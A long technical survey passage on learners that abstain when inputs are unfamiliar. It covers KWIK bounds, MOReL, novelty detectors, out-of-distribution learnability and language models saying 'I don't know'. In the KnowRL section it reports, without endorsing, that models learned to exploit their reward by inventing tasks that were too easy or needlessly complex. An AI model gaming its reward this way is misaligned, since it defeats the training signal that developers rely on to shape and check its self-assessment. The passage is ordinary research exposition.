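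Another way to get a linear problem is to train a network, freeze all but its last layer, and let a KWIK learner choose that layer's weights. The frozen layers convert each input into a list of features. According to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014), a linear function with p features and k outputs has an eluder dimension on the order of k·p, ignoring logarithms. With 512 features and one output, the learner refuses at most 512 times if there is no noise. With noise and ε = 0.1, the d²/ε² estimate gives about 26 million refusals, regardless of the number of pixels.

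This approach would suit a designer who trusts the features. The learner refuses when the feature vector points in a direction with too little data, so it can recognise an unfamiliar combination of familiar features. But if none of the 512 features changes when there is ice on the road, the learner can't tell the icy bend from the dry one. The guarantee rests on the assumption that the true function is linear in the features, which rules this case out.

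### Assuming smoothness

A designer could instead use the Lipschitz condition mentioned earlier, which lets a learner repeat the outcome of a nearby input. Suppose every entry of the input lies between 0 and 1, and the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any entry. If the input space is divided into cells with sides of ε/L, the learner needs to refuse at most once in each cell. With n entries, there are (L/ε)^n cells.

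| Input entries | Cells for L = 1 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

This works for any function, including a neural network, that satisfies the limit. But on the ±1 inputs from the start of this section, it doesn't rule out the exceptions unless L is small. Any two of those inputs differ by 2 in at least one entry, so a function with L = 1/2 can still be 1 at one of them and 0 at all the rest.

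With stronger smoothness assumptions, the learner needs fewer cells. If the slope also changes slowly, a linear function is accurate to about ε over a cell with sides of about √ε, and learning that function takes n + 1 refusals per cell. For ten entries and ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of refusals from 10²⁰ to about 10¹¹, ignoring constants. The number still grows exponentially with n.

Real inputs, such as photographs of roads, occupy a tiny part of the set of all possible pixel values. If that part has only a few dimensions, the learner needs to cover far fewer cells, which limits how often it refuses ordinary photographs. Refusals on unusual inputs have no such limit, because an input can be unfamiliar by lying outside that part, where an adversary has an exponential number of cells to choose from.

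### Guarantees for randomly drawn inputs

The remaining reply is to drop the assumption that an adversary chooses the inputs. If inputs come from a fixed distribution, it is acceptable for a learner to be wrong about exceptions that it will almost never see.

Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proves such a guarantee for networks that may abstain. His setting is active learning, in which the learner chooses which of many unlabeled inputs to have labeled. The usual guarantees for active learning require labels with little noise. Zhu's algorithm NeuralCAL++ avoids that requirement by abstaining, and each abstention counts as slightly less error than a coin-toss guess. The number of labels it needs to bring its excess error down to ε grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Reducing the excess error from 1% to 0.01% doubles that logarithm, so if the power were 3, the learner would need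 eight times as many labels. The analysis assumes that a network can closely approximate the true probability of each label.

Abstention here means something different from a KWIK refusal. NeuralCAL++ saves labels by abstaining where the two labels are almost equally likely, since more data would not help it choose between them. Its abstention can therefore indicate that an outcome is unpredictable even when the input is familiar. A KWIK learner estimating the bias of a fair coin refuses only until it has seen enough tosses, then predicts 0.5.

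If an adversary may inject inputs among the random ones, the known bounds are weak even for one neuron. For neurons with a yes-or-no output and p input entries, Yu and Blanchard bound AbstainBoost's needless abstentions over T rounds by p^4.67·T^(1−α), ignoring constants and logarithms, where α again sets the trade-off with mistakes. For p = 30, the first factor is about 8 million. At α = 1/4, still ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound doesn't rule out abstaining on every random input until the run is about 4 × 10²⁷ rounds long.

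Without injected inputs, average error is a weak standard for rare dangers. If all combinations in the plant are equally likely, a network that labels every one safe has an error rate below one in a billion, which satisfies any limit a designer could realistically set.

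## Novelty detectors in deep reinforcement learning and image recognition

No KWIK guarantee covers a whole class of neural networks, so engineers who use networks rely on novelty detectors instead. A novelty detector calculates a score for each input and treats the input as unfamiliar if its score passes a threshold. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem about an agent with an ideal detector and then test the agent with a practical one, so their work shows what is lost when a practical detector replaces the ideal one.

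### Planning to stay where the model is accurate

MOReL is an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour. The agent can't explore or ask a mentor, so it can't fill gaps in the record. If it simply fits a model to the record and plans with that, the planner favours places where the model is too optimistic, because it searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward. If the model badly overrates 1% of state-action pairs, a good planner may well find a policy that leads directly to them.

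MOReL guards against this by changing the model.

1. It learns from the record how actions change the state.
2. A detector labels every state-action pair as known or unknown.
3. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent receives a reward of −κ at every step forever.
4. The agent follows the best policy in this pessimistic MDP.

This is R-max with the sign reversed, since R-max gives its fictitious state the highest reward instead of a penalty.

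Under the detector's definition, a state-action pair is known only if the total variation distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one is guaranteed to be at most α. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. A pair without this guarantee is unknown, even if the model happens to be right about it.

Suppose rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, κ = R_max, and the agent knows how episodes start. Kidambi and colleagues prove that for every policy,

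pessimistic value ≤ real value + 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)²

pessimistic value ≥ real value − 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)² − (2R_max/(1 − γ))·E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment, and E denotes the expected value.

The first inequality limits how much the model can overestimate a policy's value. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.18, where values can range from −10 to 10. The second inequality limits how much the model can underestimate a policy's value. Its last term is about 0.1 for a policy that first reaches an unknown pair after 50 steps, but 20 for one that starts there.

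The proof compares a run of the policy in the model with a run in the real environment. On known pairs, the two runs can be matched so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − α at each step. Once the policy reaches an unknown pair, the model gives it the lowest possible reward from then on, so it can't earn less in the real environment after that point.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the agent does at least about as well as the policy that produced the record. The proof requires an actual detector, so they assume a finite MDP and count how often each state-action pair appears, as R-max does. Their experiments use robot simulations in which positions and speeds vary continuously, so almost no state appears twice and counting is useless.

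### Four networks in place of a guarantee

In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same record, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. The score for a state-action pair is the largest distance between any two of the networks' predictions of the next state. The threshold is the average score on the record plus β standard deviations, and they tune β.

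MOReL worked well by the standards of 2020. It had the best average result on 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and data set, while the next best method led on 5. On D4RL, another set of tasks, where an expert policy scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 and the runner-up 54.9. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes MOReL as the canonical method for penalising a model's predictions outside the data.

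One experiment varies the threshold for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement on the record.

| Threshold | Value in the pessimistic model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No detector | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With a very low threshold, the agent treats so much as unknown that it learns a poor policy. The model overrates the policy by 7% with a threshold of 5 and by 30% without a detector. The detector helps, but the theorem doesn't determine where to set the threshold. Kidambi and colleagues set such parameters by running policies in the real environment, which here is a simulator. That isn't possible for someone who wants to learn from hospital records because experiments on patients are too dangerous.

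The four networks do not guarantee the premise that predictions are accurate on known pairs. A KWIK learner predicts when all the hypotheses that fit the data agree, and realizability ensures that the truth is one of them. MOReL's practical detector checks only four of the networks that fit the data, and the truth need not be close to any of them. The four may agree because the data determine the answer or because they all make the same mistake.

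The premise is false in these simulators, because the same state and action always produce the same next state, while the model predicts a bell curve around its estimate. The total variation distance between a single point and a bell curve is 1 however close they are, so no state-action pair is known for any α below 1. A theorem based on the distance between predicted and actual states would avoid this technicality, but it would still need a guarantee that the distance is small.

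### Other scores for unfamiliarity

MOReL's four networks form a deep ensemble, and the members of a deep ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose several ReLU networks learn x² from inputs between 0 and 1. A ReLU network is exactly linear beyond the last point where a neuron switches on or off. If that point is below 1 for every network and their slopes beyond it are between 1.9 and 2, they predict between 4.8 and 5 at x = 3. Their predictions differ by at most 0.2, although the true value is 9.

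Random network distillation needs only two networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, so its output is an arbitrary but fixed function of the input. The second learns to imitate the target on the training inputs. The difference between their outputs is the novelty score, on the assumption that the second network will imitate the target poorly on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

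The score can be low on an unfamiliar input if the second network imitates the target too well on inputs it wasn't trained on. As an extreme case, suppose both networks are linear and the target computes 2x₁ − x₂. After learning the target's outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second network matches it everywhere, including at (50, −50). The score also depends only on the input, not on what happens next, so it stays low if a robot's motor starts to fail while its camera shows a familiar room.

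Pseudo-counts extend R-max's counters to inputs that never repeat exactly. They require a density model, which estimates how probable each input is.

1. The density model gives a probability ρ for the input x.
2. It trains on x once more and gives a new probability ρ′.
3. If these were ordinary frequencies, x would have appeared N times in n observations, with ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Eliminating n gives the pseudo-count:

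N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

An input that appeared 3 times in 100 has ρ = 0.03 and ρ′ = 4/101, and the formula returns 3. A low pseudo-count means "unknown". But the density model may assign an input a high probability because it resembles others, and one more example may hardly change that probability. If ρ = 0.03 and ρ′ = 0.0301, the pseudo-count is 291, even if the input has never appeared before.

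Researchers developed random network distillation and pseudo-counts mainly to reward agents for exploring. If their novelty scores are low for a state that is actually new, an exploring agent loses a chance to learn, but a cautious agent that relies on the same scores may enter a dangerous state.

### Confidence far from the training data

An image classifier already produces a number that looks like a measure of familiarity. It calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence. A designer could reject every image on which the confidence is low.

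Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that checking for low confidence fails to detect inputs far enough from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by ever larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the score with the highest rate keeps growing and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. If there are two classes and the gap between their scores is half the factor, the confidence is 73% at a factor of 2 and 99.3% at a factor of 10.

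The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two class scores change in exactly the same way within a region. But it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested real classifiers on images of random noise. They scaled up the pixel values until the confidence reached 99.9%, then brought them back into the permitted range. The classifiers were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images, depending on which of four image collections they had trained on.

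As a remedy, they proposed training the classifier to have low confidence on noise and on the most misleading images close to that noise. The table shows results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The confidence threshold is set so that the classifier accepts 95% of new CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | Accepted after ordinary training | Accepted after the remedy |
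|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82% | 0% |
| House numbers | 78% | 12% |
| Photographs of other kinds of objects | 72% | 71% |

The remedy works perfectly on the kind of image it trains on and well on house numbers, but it makes almost no difference for photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that a different design, radial basis function networks, whose output depends on the distance to stored examples, assigns almost equal probability to every class far from the training data. But these networks don't solve the problem of unfamiliar images that lie close to familiar ones.

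### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

Another approach is to train a density model on the images and reject any input to which it assigns a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a more probable image. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model assigned a house number roughly 2^3300 times the probability of a photograph of the kind it had trained on.

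Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained on pictures of clothing, which assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other types of density model gave similar results. The effect is not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers independently follows the same bell curve around a medium grey. The most probable image is then uniformly grey, with a log-density 0.72 bits per dimension higher than that of a typical image. Yet the model would almost never produce it, because almost all images vary a lot. For one version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap partly by the means and variances of the two image collections. An unfamiliar collection with less variation can lie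 near the centre of the familiar one, where the density is highest.

A designer could reject images that are unusually probable as well as unusually improbable ones. This would catch many of the house numbers, but it would work less well when familiar and unfamiliar images get similar probabilities. For example, a model trained on the large ImageNet collection gave CIFAR-10 photographs only modestly higher probabilities than ImageNet images.

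### Why no detector works for every shift

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right score yet. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether a detector can exist at all. They extend the impossibility theorems of *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2022. The learner trains only on familiar examples. At test time it receives a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs, and it must classify the familiar ones and reject the rest. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, for every permitted mixture, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest error possible with its hypothesis class as the training set grows.

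This is impossible if every mixture is permitted, because familiar and foreign inputs can overlap. It can be impossible even if they never overlap. Suppose inputs are numbers, with half the familiar ones between 0 and 1, the other half between 2 and 3, and all the foreign ones between 1 and 2. Each of the learner's hypotheses accepts a single interval and rejects everything else.

If 10% of test inputs are foreign, the best choice is to accept everything from 0 to 3, with an error of 10%. If 90% are foreign, accepting only one of the two familiar groups is better, with an error of 5%. The training data contain no foreign inputs, so they are the same in both cases, and the learner can't tell which choice to make no matter how much training data it has.

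A richer hypothesis class could accept both groups and reject the gap between them. But Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, a learner can accept only the inputs it has seen and wait until it has seen nearly all the familiar ones, like the memorising learner in the bar example. Digital images are finite in number, but there are far too many to memorise.

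The theorems do not rule out detectors with a narrower task. Fang and colleagues give conditions under which detection is learnable, including cases where foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different algorithms. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform standard, which doesn't require one sample size to be enough for every case. A designer with a fixed amount of data may therefore still have too little for the case at hand.

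### Detecting faults in a lunar lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compare eight detectors on a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fit each detector to 30 normal flights, then run 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. A flight lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins at step 166.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the faulty part of a flight is higher than one from the same steps of a normal flight. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The table shows seven of the faults, each with the detector that had the highest AUROC. The fourth column gives the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The last column gives the average delay at the threshold the detector actually used, with the delay counted as 334 steps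 if it raised no alarm.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck engine control | Density estimate | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement exaggerated | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
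| Readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The detectors are nearly perfect when a fault makes the readings themselves look strange, but they do badly when each reading looks normal and only its relation to earlier readings or to the agent's actions has changed. Performance also depends on the fault's severity. For exaggerated movements, the prediction-error detector's AUROC falls from 0.927 to 0.608 when the fault is an eighth as severe.

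That detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.874. It uses an ensemble of networks to predict many possible next states and measures how far the closest one is from the actual next state, so it can't give a warning until after the agent has acted. Ensemble disagreement, the kind of score MOReL uses, is available before the agent acts but averaged only 0.720. It depends only on the state and the planned action, so a broken engine doesn't affect it until the lander has drifted into an unusual state.

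Mittag and colleagues present these figures as a demonstration in one environment with one agent, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

### The case for detectors without a proof

A defender of these methods would compare an agent that has a detector with one that has none, rather than with a KWIK learner that nobody can build. In the hopping experiment, the agent with the best threshold earned 28% more than the agent without a detector. Designers can also test a detector on the failures they expect. For example, *InFeR* (2025) builds detectors into policies that steer by camera. In its evaluation on 180 trajectories, half normal and half with a failure near the end, these detectors outperformed existing methods.

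An engineer can prove a limit on one of the two error rates, the rate of false alarms. If the engineer records the highest score in each of 999 normal flights, sets the threshold at the highest of those scores, and the next flight comes from the same source, the chance of a false alarm on that flight is at most 1 in 1,000, however badly the networks behind the score perform. The proof doesn't limit the rate of missed faults, and a threshold that high will miss many. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for the prediction-error detector in a similar way, at the highest score on normal data it hadn't trained on, which is why its alarms came so late.

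A lower threshold catches more faults but may produce too many alarms to be useful. Suppose one step in 1,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faulty steps with false alarms on 17% of normal ones, as in the table's fourth row. Then only about one alarm in 180 is genuine. That may be acceptable if each alarm briefly slows a warehouse robot, but not if each one calls a person.

A detector's measured error rate applies only to the kinds of shift it was tested on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns that performance depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar samples, and that neural networks lack the theoretical guarantees that safety certification needs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds a similar limit in a related task, predicting how accurate a model will be on unfamiliar data. Across 29 test sets, the methods it compares worked for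 some shifts, such as artificially corrupted images, but not for all the complex ones that occur in reality. In the lunar lander, an engineer who tested the time-series detector only on noisy sensors would have measured an AUROC of 0.999 and missed that it scored 0.533, barely better than chance, on late readings.

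## Language models that say "I don't know"

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Developers first train it on a huge collection of documents (pretraining), then use examples and rewards to turn this base model into an assistant (post-training). The model can decline a question without a separate detector, because "I don't know" is one of the texts it can produce. This reply looks just like a KWIK refusal, but it comes with very little of the KWIK guarantee.

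| | KWIK learner | Language model trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the truth | It lies in a stated hypothesis class | None stated |
| Confident errors | None in the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ | No proven limit |
| What leads to "I don't know" | The data leave the answer open within the class | The question resembles ones where training favoured "I don't know" |
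| Number of abstentions | At most the KWIK bound | No proven limit |
| After an abstention | The learner sees the outcome | Usually nobody supplies the answer |

Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) show in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* how a model can learn from examples when it needs outside knowledge. They start from recorded runs in which every action is correct, and have an untrained agent propose the next action at each step. If the agent is wrong twice, they label the step as one that needs outside knowledge. They then train the agent to output a special marker at such steps, which triggers the retrieval of an entry from a small knowledge base.

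On simulated household tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged a reward of 84.3 out of 100 while using outside knowledge for 15% of its actions. The best method that added knowledge to every action averaged 77.6 with the same model. But the labels exist only for situations where somebody already knows the correct action. In a situation unlike those, whether the marker appears depends on how the network happens to generalise.

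### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining works against abstention. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a well-fitted base model will produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if every document it trains on is true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that "true" here means only that the source of the documents can produce the statement, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

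The paper's main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only by luck or by having seen the date in its training text. The paper estimates how often a question will concern somebody new from the share of training examples that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many names came up only once, many others probably haven't come up yet. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only ones about that person, about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people the model has never encountered.

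Suppose the source always gives a date when it mentions a birthday. A model that imitates it must then give dates for unfamiliar people too. The best it can do is spread its guesses evenly over 365 days, so it gets these people's birthdays wrong 364 times in 365. If they account for 20% of all birthdays, its overall error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The theorem allows for chance and for models that imitate imperfectly. With probability at least 99%,

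error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − m

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share that appear once, and m measures miscalibration. With s = 20%, the bound is empty for N = 10,000, because the third term alone is 90%. For 100 million examples that term falls to 1.5%, and the bound is 18% minus m.

The quantity m is the total probability that the model gives to all answers it assigns a probability above 1/364, minus the total that the source gives to those same answers. When the model spreads its guesses evenly, no date for an unfamiliar person passes 1/364, the two totals are equal, and m is 0. A model that always replied "I don't know" about unfamiliar people would give all its probability for those people to a reply that the source never gives. Its m would be 20%, which cancels the bound, and this model never errs.

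Pretraining pushes m towards zero, because whenever the two totals differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the training text better. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from stored answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

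For birthdays, that program would refuse to answer for each new person, like the memorising learner in the bar. Adding sentences such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" to the training text doesn't produce this behaviour, because they reflect gaps in the writer's knowledge, which may differ from the gaps in the model's.

The birthday result follows from a more general theorem about a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model is used to classify these statements, accepting each one whose probability passes a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that if there are many more possible errors than valid statements, a well-calibrated model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as this classifier misjudges statements. Whatever makes it hard to tell valid statements from errors therefore also causes hallucinations.

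One such cause is a model that represents the right rule badly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out, correctly counted one. Another cause is a question unlike the training text. The theorem assumes that questions come from the same distribution in training and in use, and Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the distributions differ.

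### When a guess is worth more than silence

Post-training could reward a model for admitting ignorance, but developers also want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", even guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, improves the expected score.

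A penalty changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer that is correct with probability p then has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score for answering, which should be compared with 0 for abstaining.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
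|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 3, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%, so a model that is 80% sure should answer. If L is 9, the threshold is 90%, and the same model should abstain. (The 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) As L grows, the threshold approaches certainty, which is the KWIK standard.

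In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they are inconsistent.

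Without a stated rule, the remedy reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer chasing accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the remedy improved the score at every penalty. (If wrong answers cost nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

More worryingly, without the remedy all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, although it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The experiment used default settings, and Kalai and colleagues don't present it as a controlled comparison between the models.

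### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no answer that anyone could learn. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at it on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models get the most training.

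Language models may fail to say "I don't know" because they don't act on information they already have. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, but often don't explicitly abstain on the unsolvable ones. If that is right, better training could improve abstention without teaching the model any new facts.

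Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, try to do this with rewards. They cite earlier research in which even leading models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. In their method, a model invents tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight more times. The reward is the share of those judgments that agree with the majority, so seven matching judgments out of eight give a reward of 0.875. The method doesn't check whether the model can do the task, so a model that wrongly calls a task feasible all eight times gets the full reward.

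Kale and Dhami also found that the models learned to exploit the reward by inventing tasks that were far too easy or needlessly complex, so they added filters to remove such tasks. After 30 rounds of training, results had improved on two tests.

| Model | Consistency on its own tasks, before | After | F1 on outside questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
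| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

Kale and Dhami report relative gains of up to 28% in consistency and 12% in F1. In percentage points, Llama's consistency rose by 9.4 and its F1 by 7. The consistency test again compares the model's judgments with each other, while the F1 test uses 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions with outside labels. If F1 here measures how well a model detects unanswerable questions, it combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that are flagged. A program that flagged all 1,000 questions would then score 66.7%. After training, Llama would still be below that score and Qwen barely above it.

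*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 18 models from 2024 and 2025 judge whether they can solve each of 453 expert-level questions. Each model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it gets the question again and replies "yes" or "no" to whether it can solve it. The score is the share of cases in which the model replied "yes" and its answer was correct, or replied "no" and its answer was wrong.

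Random replies of "yes" and "no" on this task would match the outcome half the time, however many questions the model got right, though the benchmark lists a chance level of 20.2%. On the 15 questions that people also answered, scores ran from 29% for Claude 3 Haiku to 63% for o4-mini, and 12 of the 18 models scored below 50%. Fifteen questions is a small sample, even with repeated trials. A model with no insight can also score well, since one that solves 30% of the questions and always says "no" gets 70%.

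Li, Xu and colleagues report that even the weakest of three groups of people beat the median model on self-awareness by 50.6%. That gap may be partly an artefact, because they assigned people a perfect score on one of the other self-awareness tasks, recognising one's own writing, after a pilot with three participants.

### Controlling the average error

One line of research does offer a proof, by adding a learner that decides which of the language model's answers to show. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes such a learner, called ExAUL. Conformal methods use past errors to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. For each question, ExAUL follows these steps:

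1. The language model writes an answer, and a scoring function gives it a confidence f between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments, f measures how well five sampled answers agree.
2. ExAUL draws a threshold from 1,000 evenly spaced values. Thresholds that have done well so far are more likely to come up.
3. If f reaches the threshold, the user sees the answer and marks it right or wrong. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know", and ExAUL learns nothing about whether the answer was right.
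4. ExAUL updates the thresholds. On a scale where a wrong answer costs about 1 and a correct one nothing, an abstention costs about α, the target error rate.

With α = 0.1, abstaining has a lower expected loss than answering when the answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, as in a test with a penalty of 9.

One mark provides information about many thresholds. If the user marks an answer with f = 0.8 as wrong, that counts against every threshold up to 0.8, because each would have shown the same answer. Likewise, an abstention at f = 0.3 reveals the loss for every threshold above 0.3. Because ExAUL uses this extra information, its guarantee shrinks at the same rate as if ExAUL saw the correct answer every time.

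The theorem limits the share of wrong answers among all the answers shown. If a system answers half of 30,000 questions, then with 95% confidence this share exceeds the target by at most 14 percentage points. If it answers half of three million, the limit is 1.4 points. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing all of the system's earlier responses.

The proof holds for any language model and any scoring function, so it doesn't need realizability. If either is poor, the system abstains more often or takes longer to approach the target. The feedback is also easier to get than a KWIK learner's, since users can often recognise a wrong answer, whereas a KWIK learner needs someone to supply the right answer after it refuses.

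In exchange, ExAUL gives a much weaker guarantee about any single answer. With a 10% error target, a system that has answered 9,000 easy questions correctly can then get 1,000 unfamiliar ones wrong in a row and still meet the target, while a KWIK learner would have failed at the first error. Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of question. If the error rate is 5% on 900 familiar questions and 55% on 100 unfamiliar ones, there are 100 errors in 1,000 answers, which is exactly 10%.

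Something similar happened when Lee and colleagues mixed questions from two collections, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was about 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions, whatever the mix. When GPT-5.4, a model released in 2026, answered the two kinds of question in random order, the overall error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four-fifths did.

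In another experiment, a second model played a user who asked GPT-5.4 about passages of text. After 15,000 questions, 11% of the answers ExAUL let through were wrong, compared with about 19% when GPT-5.4 answered everything. Language models also marked the answers in these tests. On a sample of about 4,300 answers to Natural Questions, their marks agreed with human judgments 92% of the time, so the 8% disagreement is nearly as large as the error rate ExAUL was supposed to reach.

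### How far the model's own doubt can be trusted

Language models carry usable information about what they know. Kadavath and colleagues argued this in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Kalai and colleagues cite as evidence that a model's replies and its internal activity both help predict whether it is right. In a small test of their own, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The model should have abstained, but the disagreement among its replies was a signal that it was guessing. The remedy that asks twice relies on the same signal, as does ExAUL's score.

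This signal works well for facts without a pattern, where wrong guesses vary. It works less well when the errors have a common cause. If the training text repeats a misconception, a model may give the same wrong answer five times out of five. A false premise in the question, or a new kind of problem that resembles an old one, can also mislead every attempt in the same way. Agreement then shows only consistency, as with MOReL's four networks.

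A developer can measure how reliable the signal is only on questions whose answers somebody can check, and these tend to resemble the questions used to train the model or set the threshold. The developer therefore has the fewest measurements on unfamiliar inputs, where a user most needs a warning.

Continued feedback can make up for some of this. When Lee and colleagues switched from general questions to medical exam questions, ExAUL kept the error rate close to its target by abstaining more often. But this worked only because ExAUL kept receiving feedback, and it gets informative feedback only when it answers. A KWIK learner can start by refusing to answer and learn from the outcomes, whereas ExAUL starts a new subject with the threshold that suited the old one. If that threshold is too low, users have to receive wrong answers before it rises.
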